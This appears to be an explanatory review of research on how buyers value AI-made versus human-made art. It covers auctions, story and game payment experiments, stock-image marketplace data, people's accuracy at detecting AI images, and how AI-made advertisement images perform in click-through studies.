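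A few participants can have a large effect on an average price, because there is no limit on the figure they can name. Suppose nine people value a painting at £50 whoever made it, while the tenth values it at £1,000 if a person painted it and £50 if a machine did. Labelling the painting as machine-made lowers the average from £145 to £50, or by about 66%, although only one person's valuation changed.

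"Worth" is also ambiguous. A viewer may be guessing what a picture would sell for rather than what she would pay for it. She might love an AI-made harbour scene and still call it nearly worthless because anybody could quickly generate another. Her answer would then be a poor measure of how much she wants the picture, even though it is a sensible estimate of the market price.

In an East Carolina University study, described in *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026), participants had similar emotional responses to human-made and AI-made art but judged the human-made works more valuable and more complex. Andy Bowman, one of the researchers, thinks that much of art's beauty lies in the intention, time and effort behind it. John Drake, who directs the university's Center for AI in Business, holds that worth is "in the message, not the effort". The participants'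 judgments can't settle this disagreement, because someone could value a human-made work more for either its message or the effort behind it.

In their study of AI-made wall art, Wang and colleagues found that naming an artist in the prompt made people like the resulting image more and raised the amount they said they would pay for products featuring it. This is consistent with the human-making view, but the name also changes the picture, so buyers may prefer images in an accomplished artist's style whether or not they care about the artist.

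If people overstated what they would pay by the same proportion for human and AI work, the percentage gap between the two would still be informative. But people can name a low price for AI art, or threaten a boycott, without having to act on it, so only real purchases can show whether their disapproval affects what they pay.

### Auctions for prints and mugs

The *Valuing AI Art* experiments use second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid and nobody gains by bidding more or less than an item is worth to them. If four people value a print at £8, £6, £4 and £2 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays £6.

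In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, an AI label could lower the average bid without costing the seller anything. If four people would bid £8, £6, £4 and £2 for a picture without the label, the average bid is £5 and the winner pays £6. If the two lowest bidders refuse to pay for AI art, the average falls to £3.50, but the winner still pays £6. If the two highest bidders each cut their bids by £3 instead, the bids become £5, £3, £4 and £2. The average is also £3.50, but the winner pays only £4. Average bids are the better measure of how the public values AI-made pictures, while a seller's income depends on the highest bids.

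The economists Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker held the first auctions in a laboratory. In their 2024 registration of *Valuing AI Art*, they planned 12 sessions of 20 people, with 60 people in each of four conditions. Bidders in one condition knew that the prints were AI-made, and bidders in another knew that people had made them. The prints were small (A5).

The researchers first checked whether viewers could identify the source of the pictures without help. On average, viewers gave a picture a 56% chance of being human-made, and their guesses were off by about 44 percentage points. This was only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which would have been off by 50 points.

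Lane, Pickard and Walker titled their 2025 paper on these auctions *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. The silver lining would presumably have been a preference for human work that protected artists' incomes. Indifference is what we would expect if objections to AI images are mostly talk, and it is hard to reconcile with a 62% fall in hypothetical prices.

The laboratory auctions were too small to show that the label has no effect. The later plan for *Valuing AI Art* gives a standard deviation of 2.33 for bids in the two labelled conditions. With 60 people in each condition, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about £1.20. It could easily have missed a penalty of 50p, which would matter to someone selling cheap prints.

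The choice of pictures may also have made bidders less likely to care whether a picture was machine-made. The researchers kept only pictures whose source viewers couldn't identify, which ruled out visible faults as a reason for low bids. But this also excluded any human work that looked unmistakably human, and some buyers may pay extra for that quality. The auctions are therefore a good test of whether the label alone lowers bids, but a poor guide to how buyers would price an expressive oil painting against a typical generated image.

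In 2026 Timo Heinrich joined the team for a larger version with a sample meant to resemble the adult population of the United Kingdom. The human-made pictures came from art students, Newcastle University's library archives and the Kunsthalle Bremen, a German art museum. The team planned for 252 usable participants in each of four groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 58p if bids varied as much as before.

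Two of the groups bid on mugs printed with haiku. The researchers took 100 human-written poems from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright texts, and had Anthropic's Claude write others, some in imitation of the human ones. As with the pictures, they planned to use poems only if readers couldn't tell whether a person or AI had written them.

Adding a second product helps check whether any preference is specific to pictures. But a mug is useful regardless of who wrote the poem on it, so part of each bid pays for something the label can't affect. If a plain mug is worth £4 to a bidder and a good haiku adds £1, someone who considers AI poetry worthless would bid only 20% less.

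Although laboratory participants had been indifferent, the team predicted before the new experiment that AI labels would lower bids for both products. Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced the resulting paper on 23 July in *A Silver Lining?* (2026). The change in title from "No silver lining" to "A Silver Lining?" may mean that the wider public showed some preference for human work, but it doesn't establish whether bids fell or by how much.

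### Paying for the end of a story

The clearest contrast between ratings and payments comes from an experiment with a short story. Abel and Johnson gave participants a story written by OpenAI's GPT-4 but described it as unpublished and representative of the work of Jason Brown, an acclaimed author. Half of the participants learned nothing more, so they had reason to think Brown had written it, while the other half read that ChatGPT had.

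The story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, broke off as he began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment. Participants then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend typing out a text for it. The researchers picked either money or time at random, then drew an amount. Anyone whose stated limit was at least that amount would get the ending and owe the amount drawn. As in the auctions, participants couldn't get a better deal by lying about their limit.

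The AI label lowered an overall index of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the average price people would pay differed by only 0.2 cents between the two groups, on a typical price of about 18 cents, and the time they would spend typing differed by about two seconds. Reading time was about 2% shorter in the AI group, which could be due to chance.

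After stating their limits, participants said whether they would have paid a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. Nearly 62% said no, 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% more for AI writing. The most common reason for favouring human writing was that it is more meaningful (81%), followed by concern for writers' livelihoods (64%).

The people who said they would pay more for human writing did judge the AI-labelled story harshly, rating it half a standard deviation lower. They also spent slightly less time reading it. Yet what they offered for the ending hardly depended on the label. Many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are", Abel and Johnson wrote in an article quoted by Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*

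That conclusion is a little too strong, because the experiment could have missed a price penalty in line with the lower ratings. Participants who rated the story's quality one standard deviation higher were willing to pay 4.8 cents more. If the same relationship held for the label, which lowered quality ratings by 0.28 points, the price would fall by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8), or 7%. The margin of error on the price difference was roughly 2 cents either way, so a drop of 1.3 cents is compatible with the data. The experiment is still strong evidence against a fall anywhere near the 62% in the Columbia research.

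Participants had also read half of the story before naming a price, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed their principles. Choosing a picture is more like deciding whether to start a story. Abel and Johnson use reading time as a partial check, because people could have started skimming the AI-labelled story at the first line. Both groups read for about the same time, although fewer people in the AI group could later remember a detail from the story.

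Whether a purchase is private may matter even more for pictures than for stories. Abel and Johnson point out that people sometimes pay extra for human work to display their values, which nobody could do in this experiment. Unlike the end of a short story, a print hangs on the wall, where guests may ask who made it. The results therefore apply better to a phone wallpaper than to a living-room picture.

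### Games sold with and without the designer's identity

*Creative destruction* (2026) reports three studies, with a total of 1,025 participants, in which people designed simple computer games or paid to play them. The human designers instructed an AI coding agent over three rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent. Because the agent built the "human" games from people's ideas, those games are closer to a carefully prompted image than to a hand-painted one.

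Players could pay up to $1 to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. In the first study, they offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Professional designers and other creative workers took part in the second study. In the third, a new group of players also valued the games by these professionals and creative workers below the AI's.

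The researchers tested whether players would pay for human involvement in itself by comparing people who knew who had designed each game with people who didn't. Across the studies, AI-designed games earned 6.8 cents more than human-designed ones when players didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Players had noticed the labels, since they recalled them correctly for 93% of games. Without labels, they couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart.

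The researchers also told some players that their money would go to the human designer and others that it wouldn't. This didn't affect how much they offered, although concern for writers' livelihoods was a common reason in Abel and Johnson's survey.

These results also leave room for a modest preference. The margin of error around the 0.8-cent difference is roughly 6 cents either way, about 15% of what people paid for a typical game. The researchers doubt that their findings would necessarily apply to "superstar markets" such as music and books, and they suggest that buyers might pay more if they knew the maker. A painter's loyal collectors might pay more for the same reason.

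Small stakes make the lack of a visible penalty harder to interpret. Someone who objects to AI loses almost nothing by refusing a 40-cent game, so if people were willing to act on principle, they could easily do so here. But people may not think about their principles over 40 cents, and may think much harder about a £400 painting.

People may pay more for AI-made pictures if they prefer how the pictures look. For *The Creativity of AI*, researchers commissioned drawings from people and prompted Stable Diffusion to make its own versions. Participants rated the drawings for creativity and then bid on them in an auction. They rated the AI versions as more creative, and bid more for them when the subject was a landscape. Errors in the AI drawings didn't make them seem less creative and may have made them seem more so, which counts against the faults view. Because the human and AI drawings were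 different pictures, the higher bids don't rule out a penalty for AI that was smaller than the advantage of a more attractive drawing.

### What happened when a marketplace admitted AI images

The stock-image market provides evidence from ordinary purchases on a much larger scale. The platform that Goldberg and Lam studied holds almost half a billion images and videos. Its customers are mainly businesses, bloggers and journalists, who pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. A journalist writing about petrol prices, for example, might need a picture of a woman filling up her car.

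From December 2022 the platform admitted AI-made images to some markets but not others, and Goldberg and Lam compared the two groups as follows:

1. They treated each narrow search term, such as "road rage" or "tennis ball", as a separate market. This gave them 1,841 markets containing almost 3.3 million images.
2. They separated out 395 markets for real brands, such as Starbucks and Chanel. The platform barred AI from images that showed brands or were intended for news, mainly because of copyright concerns.
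3. They used the brand markets as the baseline for changes in production and sales in the markets open to AI.

The AI images carried visible labels, and the platform used software and human reviewers to check submissions for undeclared AI. A seller caught lying could lose the account and every image in it. Buyers could filter AI images out of their searches, so those who strongly objected could have avoided them.

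The platform also charged the same for every image, so customers got no discount for choosing an AI-made one. On a plan that cost $30 for 10 images, the artist would receive about $1 for each image a customer used, whether it was a photograph or AI-generated.

Total sales rose sharply in the markets that allowed AI. The researchers' 2026 estimates are about twice as large as their May 2025 estimates for sales, and almost twice as large for production. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

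| Change caused by admitting AI images | May 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Images produced | +78% | +136% |
| Sales of images made without AI | A substantial fall | −28% |
| Sales per image produced | −22% | −23% |

A longer run of data, a different selection of markets or a change in the statistical model could produce a revision of this size. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern, which is the same in both versions. Customers bought many more images in total but fewer made without AI, and the average image became over a fifth less likely to sell.

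The 2026 figures also imply that AI-made images accounted for most sales. If a market had sold 100 images without the policy, it would sell 182 with it. Of these, 72 would be made without AI and 110, or about 60%, with AI. That would be hard to explain if most customers refused to use labelled AI images.

The rise in sales shows that buyers did not penalise AI images severely. In Goldberg and Lam's model of the market, customers spend time searching and buy an image only if it suits them well enough. If AI images were cheap to make but much less appealing, they would crowd the search results, customers would give up and total sales would fall. Even if customers liked AI images somewhat less on average, the greater choice more than made up for it.

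*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) describes the same study for general readers, and its title fairly summarises the main effects. In the 2025 estimates, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, while the number working without AI fell by 23%. Those who stayed faced far more competition for each sale. An artist can therefore lose income to AI even if customers like human work just as much as before.

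The effects also varied by subject. Artists working without AI fared better in markets for pictures of people. The platform requires a legal release from anyone whose likeness appears, which may be harder to arrange for a generated face. The researchers think this helped AI and non-AI pictures coexist. In small markets for unusual subjects, production shifted almost completely to AI. Customers who need an obscure scene may have had few good photographs to choose from, so even a buyer who mildly dislikes AI might settle for a generated picture.

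### What the stock market can't show

The success of AI stock images is evidence against the claim that buyers will avoid any picture with an AI label. It barely weakens the human-making view, which predicts little or no penalty for stock images because customers are rarely paying for an artist's story.

The person who buys a stock image is often not its final audience. An editor may choose a generated picture that readers dislike, but their complaints won't affect the platform's sales unless the editor changes suppliers. An editor with no personal objection to generated pictures may still avoid them to protect a publication's reputation.

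Uniform prices hide any discount that customers would demand for AI-made images. Suppose customers value an AI-made image at £9 and an equally suitable photograph at £10. If sellers could set their own prices, the AI image might sell for £1 less. When both cost £8, a customer who finds only the AI image will still buy it, so the sale doesn't reveal the £1 difference. The difference affects sales only when a customer finds both and picks the photograph.

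AI images also sold in large numbers partly because there were so many of them. Going by the 2025 estimates, they made up about half of all new images in the markets that accepted them. Customers choosing at random would buy many AI images without preferring them. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would need to compare sales of labelled AI images with sales of equally suitable images made without AI.

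Goldberg and Lam's measure of quality could help with such a comparison. They trained a model on images uploaded before the policy to predict, from what an image shows, whether it would sell. The model is far from perfect, ranking an image that sold above one that didn't about 72% of the time. By this measure, the quality of new images rose about 2% after the platform began allowing AI images. If AI images sold less often than the model predicted, buyers might be penalising the AI label, but crowding could also be the reason, because it lowers every image's chance of selling.

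The brand markets are a useful but imperfect baseline. Before the policy, 82% of their new images sold, compared with 24% in the other markets, so the two groups may have had different customers. That difference may not matter, because the method compares changes, and both groups had similar trends until December 2022. A more serious concern is that artists can work in both. If photographers who lost sales to AI began uploading more pictures of branded goods, the baseline would have shifted too.

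### Art auctions and commissions

The best-known prices for AI art come from auction houses. In November 2024, a portrait of the mathematician Alan Turing by Ai-Da, a robot, sold for $1.08 million, according to Columbia Business School. Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art, *Augmented Intelligence*, from 20 February to 5 March 2025. The sale raised over $700,000 and beat its estimates, Scientific American reports.

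About 6,500 people, including visual artists, signed an open letter amid controversy over the Christie's sale. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes how varied the work in the sale was. The artists ranged from computer art pioneers Harold Cohen and Charles Csuri to contemporary artists such as Sougwen Chung and Claire Silver. Much of the work was very different from a picture generated from a typed sentence. One lot, for example, was a painting in acrylic and oil on linen, made by a person and a machine together.

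Such sales show that some people will pay a great deal for art made with AI, but they are almost useless for estimating an average penalty. As in the example of the four bidders, a work can sell at a high price if only two people want it badly enough. Everyone else could consider the Turing portrait worthless without lowering its price. The buyers may also have wanted a piece of history, and robot portraits won't have that appeal once there are thousands of them.

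The prices are also compatible with the human-making view. A collector who buys a work by Sougwen Chung is buying from a named artist with a career and a reputation. A better test would compare prices for pieces of similar size and date that the same artists made with and without AI. Even then, the artists might use AI for different subjects or put more time into one kind of work.

Market success doesn't seem to make AI art more acceptable to people who object to it. Researchers writing in Scientific American told some participants that AI-made works had been exhibited, sold or praised. This didn't make the art more morally acceptable to people who had learned how it was made. Buyers can therefore keep paying high prices for work that critics still object to.

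In commission markets, where a customer hires an artist to make a particular picture, prices can fall for reasons other than a dislike of AI. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong's study of the leaked image generator found that average prices on a Chinese platform for commissioned art fell sharply after the leak, while the number of orders rose. If customers had only valued the pictures less, they would probably have ordered fewer. The rise in orders suggests that the pictures had become cheaper to make and that artists were passing on some of the saving.

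## How people judge pictures when nobody says who made them

Most pictures online have no reliable label, so viewers who care whether a person or AI made one have to guess. In recent studies, average accuracy has ranged from about 55% for paintings to 85% for portrait photographs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Viewers also tend to attribute the pictures they like to humans.

### How often people guess right

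The newest pictures in these studies date from July 2025. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or AI-made. The AI-made portraits came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People were right 85.2% of the time on average. They recognised 88.9% of the Imagen portraits and 80.4% of the ChatGPT ones as AI-made, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the data.

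Accuracy fell with age, especially on phones, where the trend implies a gap of about 24 points between a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old. The confidence young adults expressed in Meltwater's survey therefore has some basis, at least for portraits. Liking or disliking AI made no reliable difference to accuracy.

People do worse on photographs without faces. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) reports an April 2025 test in which 104 German-speaking adults judged whether 50 pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors were AI-made, as half of them were. Overall accuracy was 63.7%, but participants caught 87% of the pictures from the Kolors model and only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. With just five pictures per generator, a few unusually convincing ones could account for much of that gap.

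People find it even harder to tell which paintings are AI-generated. In *Judging AI-generated paintings*, Huang, Shen and Gan (2026) paired six historical paintings with imitations from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and asked 356 people to pick out the AI-made one. They chose correctly 54.9% of the time. 86% correctly identified the imitation of Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, but 67% mistook Grant Wood's original *American Gothic* for the AI-made one.

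The largest of these studies, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online quiz run by Microsoft. Its AI images came from older generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3, according to PC Gamer.

| Study | Pictures | Generators | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portrait photographs | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85.2% |
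| Högemann and colleagues | Photographs of places | Five, including FLUX.1-dev and Kolors | 63.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Paintings, in pairs | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 54.9% |
| Roca and colleagues | Mixed | Several, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6 | 62% |

None of these studies used a generator released in 2026, so they don't measure how well people recognise pictures from current ones. They also don't show accuracy falling steadily as generators improve, since the newest pictures were the easiest to catch. The choice of pictures affects accuracy too much to establish such a trend. Huang's team generated 120 candidates and discarded those with conspicuous flaws, roughly as a careful seller would. A careless seller's pictures would probably be easier to spot.

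### Clues that help and clues that mislead

Kim and Kim asked participants which clues they had used. Among phone users, only three clues were reliably associated with higher accuracy after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the other clues, and the differences were small: 4 points for texture, 2.4 for a painting-like look and 1.9 for intuition.

Högemann's participants could explain why they thought a picture was AI-made. In comments on the AI-made pictures, they mentioned style most often, particularly surfaces that looked too smooth or polished. Things that made no sense, such as odd plants or furniture, were second, followed by impossible light and reflections, and crooked lines. People rarely cited such errors in the FLUX.1-dev pictures and instead wrote that the lines were "too perfect" or that the scene felt uncanny.

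The researchers left out comments about the real photographs, so the tally can't show how often the same clues led people to mistake a real picture for an AI-generated one. A smooth, tidy look is probably one such clue. *American Gothic* has crisp outlines, a stiff frontal pose and little visible brushwork, and Huang and colleagues suggest that viewers may have taken these features as signs that a machine made it. They didn't test that explanation, and many participants may not have known the painting.

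Viewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they are right. With the FLUX.1-dev pictures, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and in the most confident group confidence exceeded accuracy by almost 80 points. For the other four generators, people who felt very sure were usually right. Viewers can't know which pattern applies because they aren't told which generator made the picture.

Studies disagree on whether art training helps people tell AI images from human ones. In Huang's study, people with no art training scored 47%, those with professional training 53%, and those with some art education 58%, the only group that clearly beat chance. But the study included only 57 professionals, and the much larger AI Art Turing Test found that artists had an advantage.

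### The AI Art Turing Test

In late 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked readers to say which ones a human had made. The set had 24 human works, from fifteenth-century panels to contemporary digital art, and 26 AI-made pictures, mostly from hobbyists. Of the 11,123 people who took part, the median participant got 60% right. Participants judged 42% of the AI-made pictures and 63% of the human works to be human-made.

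Alexander made the test hard on purpose. In his report on the results, Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, he explains that he threw out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoided the glossy style that people associate with DALL-E. He also left out human pictures with text or complicated poses, which AI handled badly at the time. The 60% therefore measures how well people separate good AI pictures from good human ones by style and quality. We can infer little from it about the average picture in a social media feed.

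Respondents relied heavily on style, although Alexander had warned them not to. In an even mix of human and AI work, they would have called about 75% of nineteenth-century-style pictures human and only 31% of digital ones. Style misled them badly on the Impressionist pictures, where a majority credited each AI-made picture to a human, but only 49% did so for the one genuine work, a Gauguin village scene.

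Apparent errors were also unreliable evidence that AI had made a picture. Some people insisted that the anatomy in Savoldo's *The Mourning of Christ*, from 1515, was bad enough to prove it was AI-made. An Ingres painting includes the name Homer in Greek letters, which look like gibberish to an English reader, and 60% of respondents judged it AI-made. Alexander attributes this to the lettering, but the percentage alone can't confirm that.

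Some viewers were better than others at telling AI images from human ones. Professional artists averaged 66%, and those who hated AI art averaged 68%. Five people got 49 out of 50, which is practically impossible by luck, although they might have recognised some works or seen the answers. An artist friend of Alexander's disliked an AI-made picture of a ruined gateway because its ornament made no sense up close. The arches trailed off, and discs that should have matched didn't. As she put it, "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them." Viewers like her may dislike AI art because they notice faults that most people miss.

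After judging all 50 pictures, respondents named a favourite. The two most popular choices were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. But AI pictures were only slightly overrepresented among favourites, making up 55.6% of them and 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged. A different selection of pictures could easily have reversed the result.

### People think a human made their favourite

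Chen and colleagues used Alexander's data to study how liking a picture relates to beliefs about who made it. The 9,152 people who had named a favourite and judged its source called it human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the same pictures among respondents who had chosen something else.

That raw gap could mislead, because some people say "human" more readily than others and some pictures look more human to everyone. The researchers adjusted for both at once, using a method called fixed effects. They compared each person's verdict on the favourite with the same person's verdicts on the other pictures, and with other people's verdicts on the same picture.

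Suppose Maya calls pictures human-made 10 points more often than the average respondent, and her favourite is a river scene that 55% of respondents call human-made. Based on her habits and the picture's looks, we would expect a 65% chance that she calls it human-made. If people in Maya's position did so 87% of the time, the remaining 22 points would be associated with the picture being their favourite.

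The actual gap was 22.1 points. It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) and human-made ones (22.4), so respondents weren't simply recognising good human work. Liking a picture best was associated with higher accuracy if it was human-made and lower accuracy if it was AI-made. The gap was positive for all 50 pictures. Hardly anybody took the ruined gateway for human work, but even there, 22% of the people who liked it best called it human-made, compared with 9% of everyone else.

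Recognition of famous paintings doesn't explain the gap, which was still 22.6 points among the 4,704 people who had seen none of the pictures before. Nor is it explained by people assuming that everything in their preferred style was made by a human, because the gap was still 19 to 20 points when the researchers compared favourites only with similar-looking pictures.

Looking for mistakes didn't help either. People who said they had mainly checked for errors, such as bad hands, had a gap of 23.4 points, about the same as people who said they had judged good or creative art to be human-made.

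### What people who hate AI art chose

Respondents also rated AI art from 1 to 5 on artistic grounds alone. The table compares the two ends of the scale.

| | Most hostile | Most favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Of those, believed a human had made it | 80% | 56% |
| Other respondents who thought those same pictures were human-made | 54% | 38% |
| Share of the whole group with an AI-made favourite they believed was human-made | 37% | 34% |
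| Average score on the test | 63.9% | 60.3% |

Hostile respondents chose AI-made pictures as their favourites less often. But 52% of the pictures were AI-made, so their rate was only slightly below what random choice would produce.

Two things explain why so many people in the most hostile group believed that their AI-made favourite was human work. They tended to choose AI pictures that looked human to everybody, as the third row shows. They were also about 9 points more likely than the most favourable group to believe that a person had made their favourite, even when both groups had chosen the same AI picture. The most hostile group was the most accurate on the test as a whole, but it identified its own AI-made favourites correctly only 20% of the time.

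Alexander points out that these people may be tired of seeing bad AI pictures in one familiar style, which he had largely kept out of the test, so it would be unfair to conclude that they don't know what they like. But the results show that a hostile opinion is a weak guide to which unlabelled picture a person will prefer. The respondents were volunteers who read a single blog, so the percentages may not hold for the general public.

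### Why liking and belief go together

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations, and more than one could be true.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as in the label experiments. If so, the link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was 24.8 points for the most hostile group and 16.6 for the most favourable. Respondents also named their favourite last, so they could have chosen from the pictures they had already decided were made by people.

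A viewer who is moved by a picture may reason that only a person could have made it. This would explain why the link between liking a picture and judging it human-made remained fairly strong among people who think highly of AI art. A few respondents gave this reason in their written comments. Respondents whose comments mentioned beauty, soul or creativity judged the picture human-made 80% of the time, but such comments were under 2% of the total.

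A viewer who sees something in a picture, such as a sense of purpose, could both like it more and be more inclined to think a person made it. Fixed effects can't remove this influence, because they adjust for what everyone sees in a picture, not for what one person sees.

People who guess that a human made a picture may then feel they ought to like it, and those who rate it first may match their guess to their rating. In an earlier experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, people gave lower ratings to images they took for computer-made, whether they rated or guessed first. Chen's team found a similar link for poems that people rated before guessing the source. These results don't rule out pressure to be consistent, which could work in either order.

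To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change either how much people like a picture or who they believe made it, while keeping the picture the same. The team proposes building on a classic finding that a good mood makes people more satisfied with their whole lives, unless something reminds them where the mood came from. Researchers could, for instance, play pleasant music while people look at pictures and remind half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If people treat pleasure as evidence of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and believing a person made it, but it should make little difference if the belief drives the pleasure. Asking people several days apart how much they like a picture and who they think made it would be a simple way to reduce the pressure to be consistent.

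For a seller, the cause matters less than how viewers react when they learn that AI made the picture. An attractive AI-made picture without a label may benefit from viewers' assumption that a person made it, and it could lose that benefit if they learn otherwise. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Popescu and colleagues in which people rated an image without knowing its source, then lowered their ratings when they learned that AI had made it. This result fits the human-making view's prediction for unlabelled pictures.

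### When viewers take human work for AI

Human artists can also suffer when people guess wrong. In Alexander's test, 84% of respondents thought AI had made Mitchell Stuart's *Victorian Megaship*, and 77% thought the same of Arslan Safiullin's picture of a neon Ferrari. Both are digital works, the kind respondents were most likely to attribute to AI.

False accusations could easily outnumber correct ones wherever most of the work is human. If a forum had 90 human-made pictures and 10 AI-made ones, and its members made mistakes at the same rate as Alexander's respondents, a typical member would suspect about 33 of the human pictures and 6 of the AI ones. Roughly five in six of those suspicions would be wrong. Members of real forums may do better, since Alexander's test was unusually hard and people may speak up only when they feel sure.

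Artists accused of using AI can find it hard to clear their names. In December 2022, moderators of Reddit's main art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran for posting what they took to be AI art. Moran had painted the picture digitally and offered the working files as proof, but a moderator replied that it looked so much like AI art that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it.

Many more people made the same mistake with the Monet post mentioned earlier. On 12 May 2026 an anonymous artist known as SHL0MS posted part of a genuine *Water Lilies* from around 1915, which hangs in Munich. The post carried X's "Made with AI" label and asked people to explain in detail why the picture was inferior to a real Monet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* that one person wrote more than 700 words on its failings. Others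 complained about muddled greens and incoherent composition, and several deleted their comments once it emerged that the painting was genuine.

The title of Creative Bloq's *How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (2026) exaggerates, since according to the article itself, the post had 7 million views but only thousands of replies. Most people who saw it did not reply, and some of them may have liked the picture. The post asked for faults, and the artist had cropped the painting, so complaints about the composition may have been partly fair. A proper experiment would have asked a second group to criticise the same crop after telling them it was a Monet.

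Some people judged the picture by how it looked rather than by its label. The painter Kendric Tonn disputed the claim that it lacked depth and called it "a very credible Monet". The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised it from its brushwork as a detail of a late Monet.

Teaching people to spot AI pictures can make them more likely to mistake real photographs for fakes. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, describe earlier training on faces that made people nearly 20 points better at catching fakes but 5 points worse at recognising real photographs. Their own 30-minute session for 32 American intelligence analysts avoided this problem. It included some real photographs and a warning against relying on any single clue. Overall accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, mainly because the analysts became 14 points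 better at recognising real pictures. The margin of error puts that gain between about 1 and 28 points, and since every analyst took the training after judging 40 pictures, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

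## How AI-made advertisements perform

Advertisements with unlabelled AI-made images generally attract about as many clicks as those with human-made images, and sometimes more. Advertisements with AI-made images do worse when the images look artificial, and a visible AI label can greatly reduce clicks. It is less clear whether these effects change how much people buy, because few studies track what customers do after clicking.

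### Comparing advertisements within the same campaign

The best field evidence comes from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 it gave advertisers a free tool that used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to produce several images from a written description. Advertisers chose which images to run, and readers saw no label saying AI had made them.

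For *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann, Netzer and Zhang compared 4,633 of these advertisements in 1,186 matched groups. The advertisements in each group belonged to the same campaign, promoted the same product, led to the same web page and started on the same day. Each group had at least one AI-made image and one human-made image. The researchers used data only from before the first advertisement in a group stopped running, because advertisers tend to run successful ones for longer.

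Slides for *AI in disguise* show two advertisements for unsold gazebos with click-through rates of 1.30% and 1.41%, and two for programming laptops with rates of 0.53% and 0.46%. The rates differed much more between products than between images for the same product.

Across all the groups combined, AI-made images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.65% for human-made images, or about 17% more clicks per view. A gap like this can appear even if the images make no difference, because AI-made images may be shown more often for products that get more clicks anyway. For example, gazebo advertisements might get clicks from 1% of views and laptop advertisements from 0.5%, whichever kind of image they use. If the gazebo seller shows AI-made images 800,000 times and human-made ones 200,000 times, and the laptop seller does the reverse, the AI-made images get 9,000 clicks from a million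 views and the human-made ones get 6,000.

Within the matched groups, the advantage disappeared. After adjustment for the wording, the price of the advertising space and the visual features of the image, AI-made images got an estimated 4% fewer clicks. The margin of error runs from about 13% fewer to 6% more, so the true difference could be zero. The study is good evidence against a large average penalty for unlabelled AI-made images, but a modest one is still possible.

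Taboola's software decides who sees each advertisement and may have shown the AI-made and human-made images to slightly different readers, so the comparison isn't a true experiment. Some advertisers may also have uploaded images made with other AI tools, which the researchers would have counted as human-made. Taboola's staff and customers said such uploads were rare.

### Scoring how artificial an image looks

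The average difference could be near zero because some AI-made images attract extra clicks while others put people off. To test this, the researchers measured perceived artificiality by asking five people on Mechanical Turk to rate each of the 1,751 images on a five-point scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated". They then converted the ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

The AI-made images averaged 0.49 and the human-made ones 0.38, so people could tell them apart only slightly. They judged 47% of the AI-made images to be likely or definitely human-made, and 25% of the human-made images to be likely or definitely AI-generated.

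The table shows the raw click-through rates. Images that left people unsure count as not looking AI-made.

| | Didn't look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made image | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made image | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These figures have the same weakness as the raw totals, so the researchers repeated the comparison within matched groups. For two images that look equally artificial, one AI-made and one human-made, their model gives the following difference in the logarithm of the odds of a click:

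0.287 − 0.518 × artificiality score

When clicks are this rare, a difference of *x* multiplies the number of clicks by about e^*x*. At a score of 0.25 ("likely human-made"), the formula gives 0.158, so the AI-made image should get about 17% more clicks. At 0.75 ("likely AI-generated"), it gives −0.10, so the AI-made image should get about 10% fewer. The two kinds of image should get equal clicks at a score of roughly 0.55. The average AI-made image scored close to that, at 0.49, which is consistent with the small overall difference.

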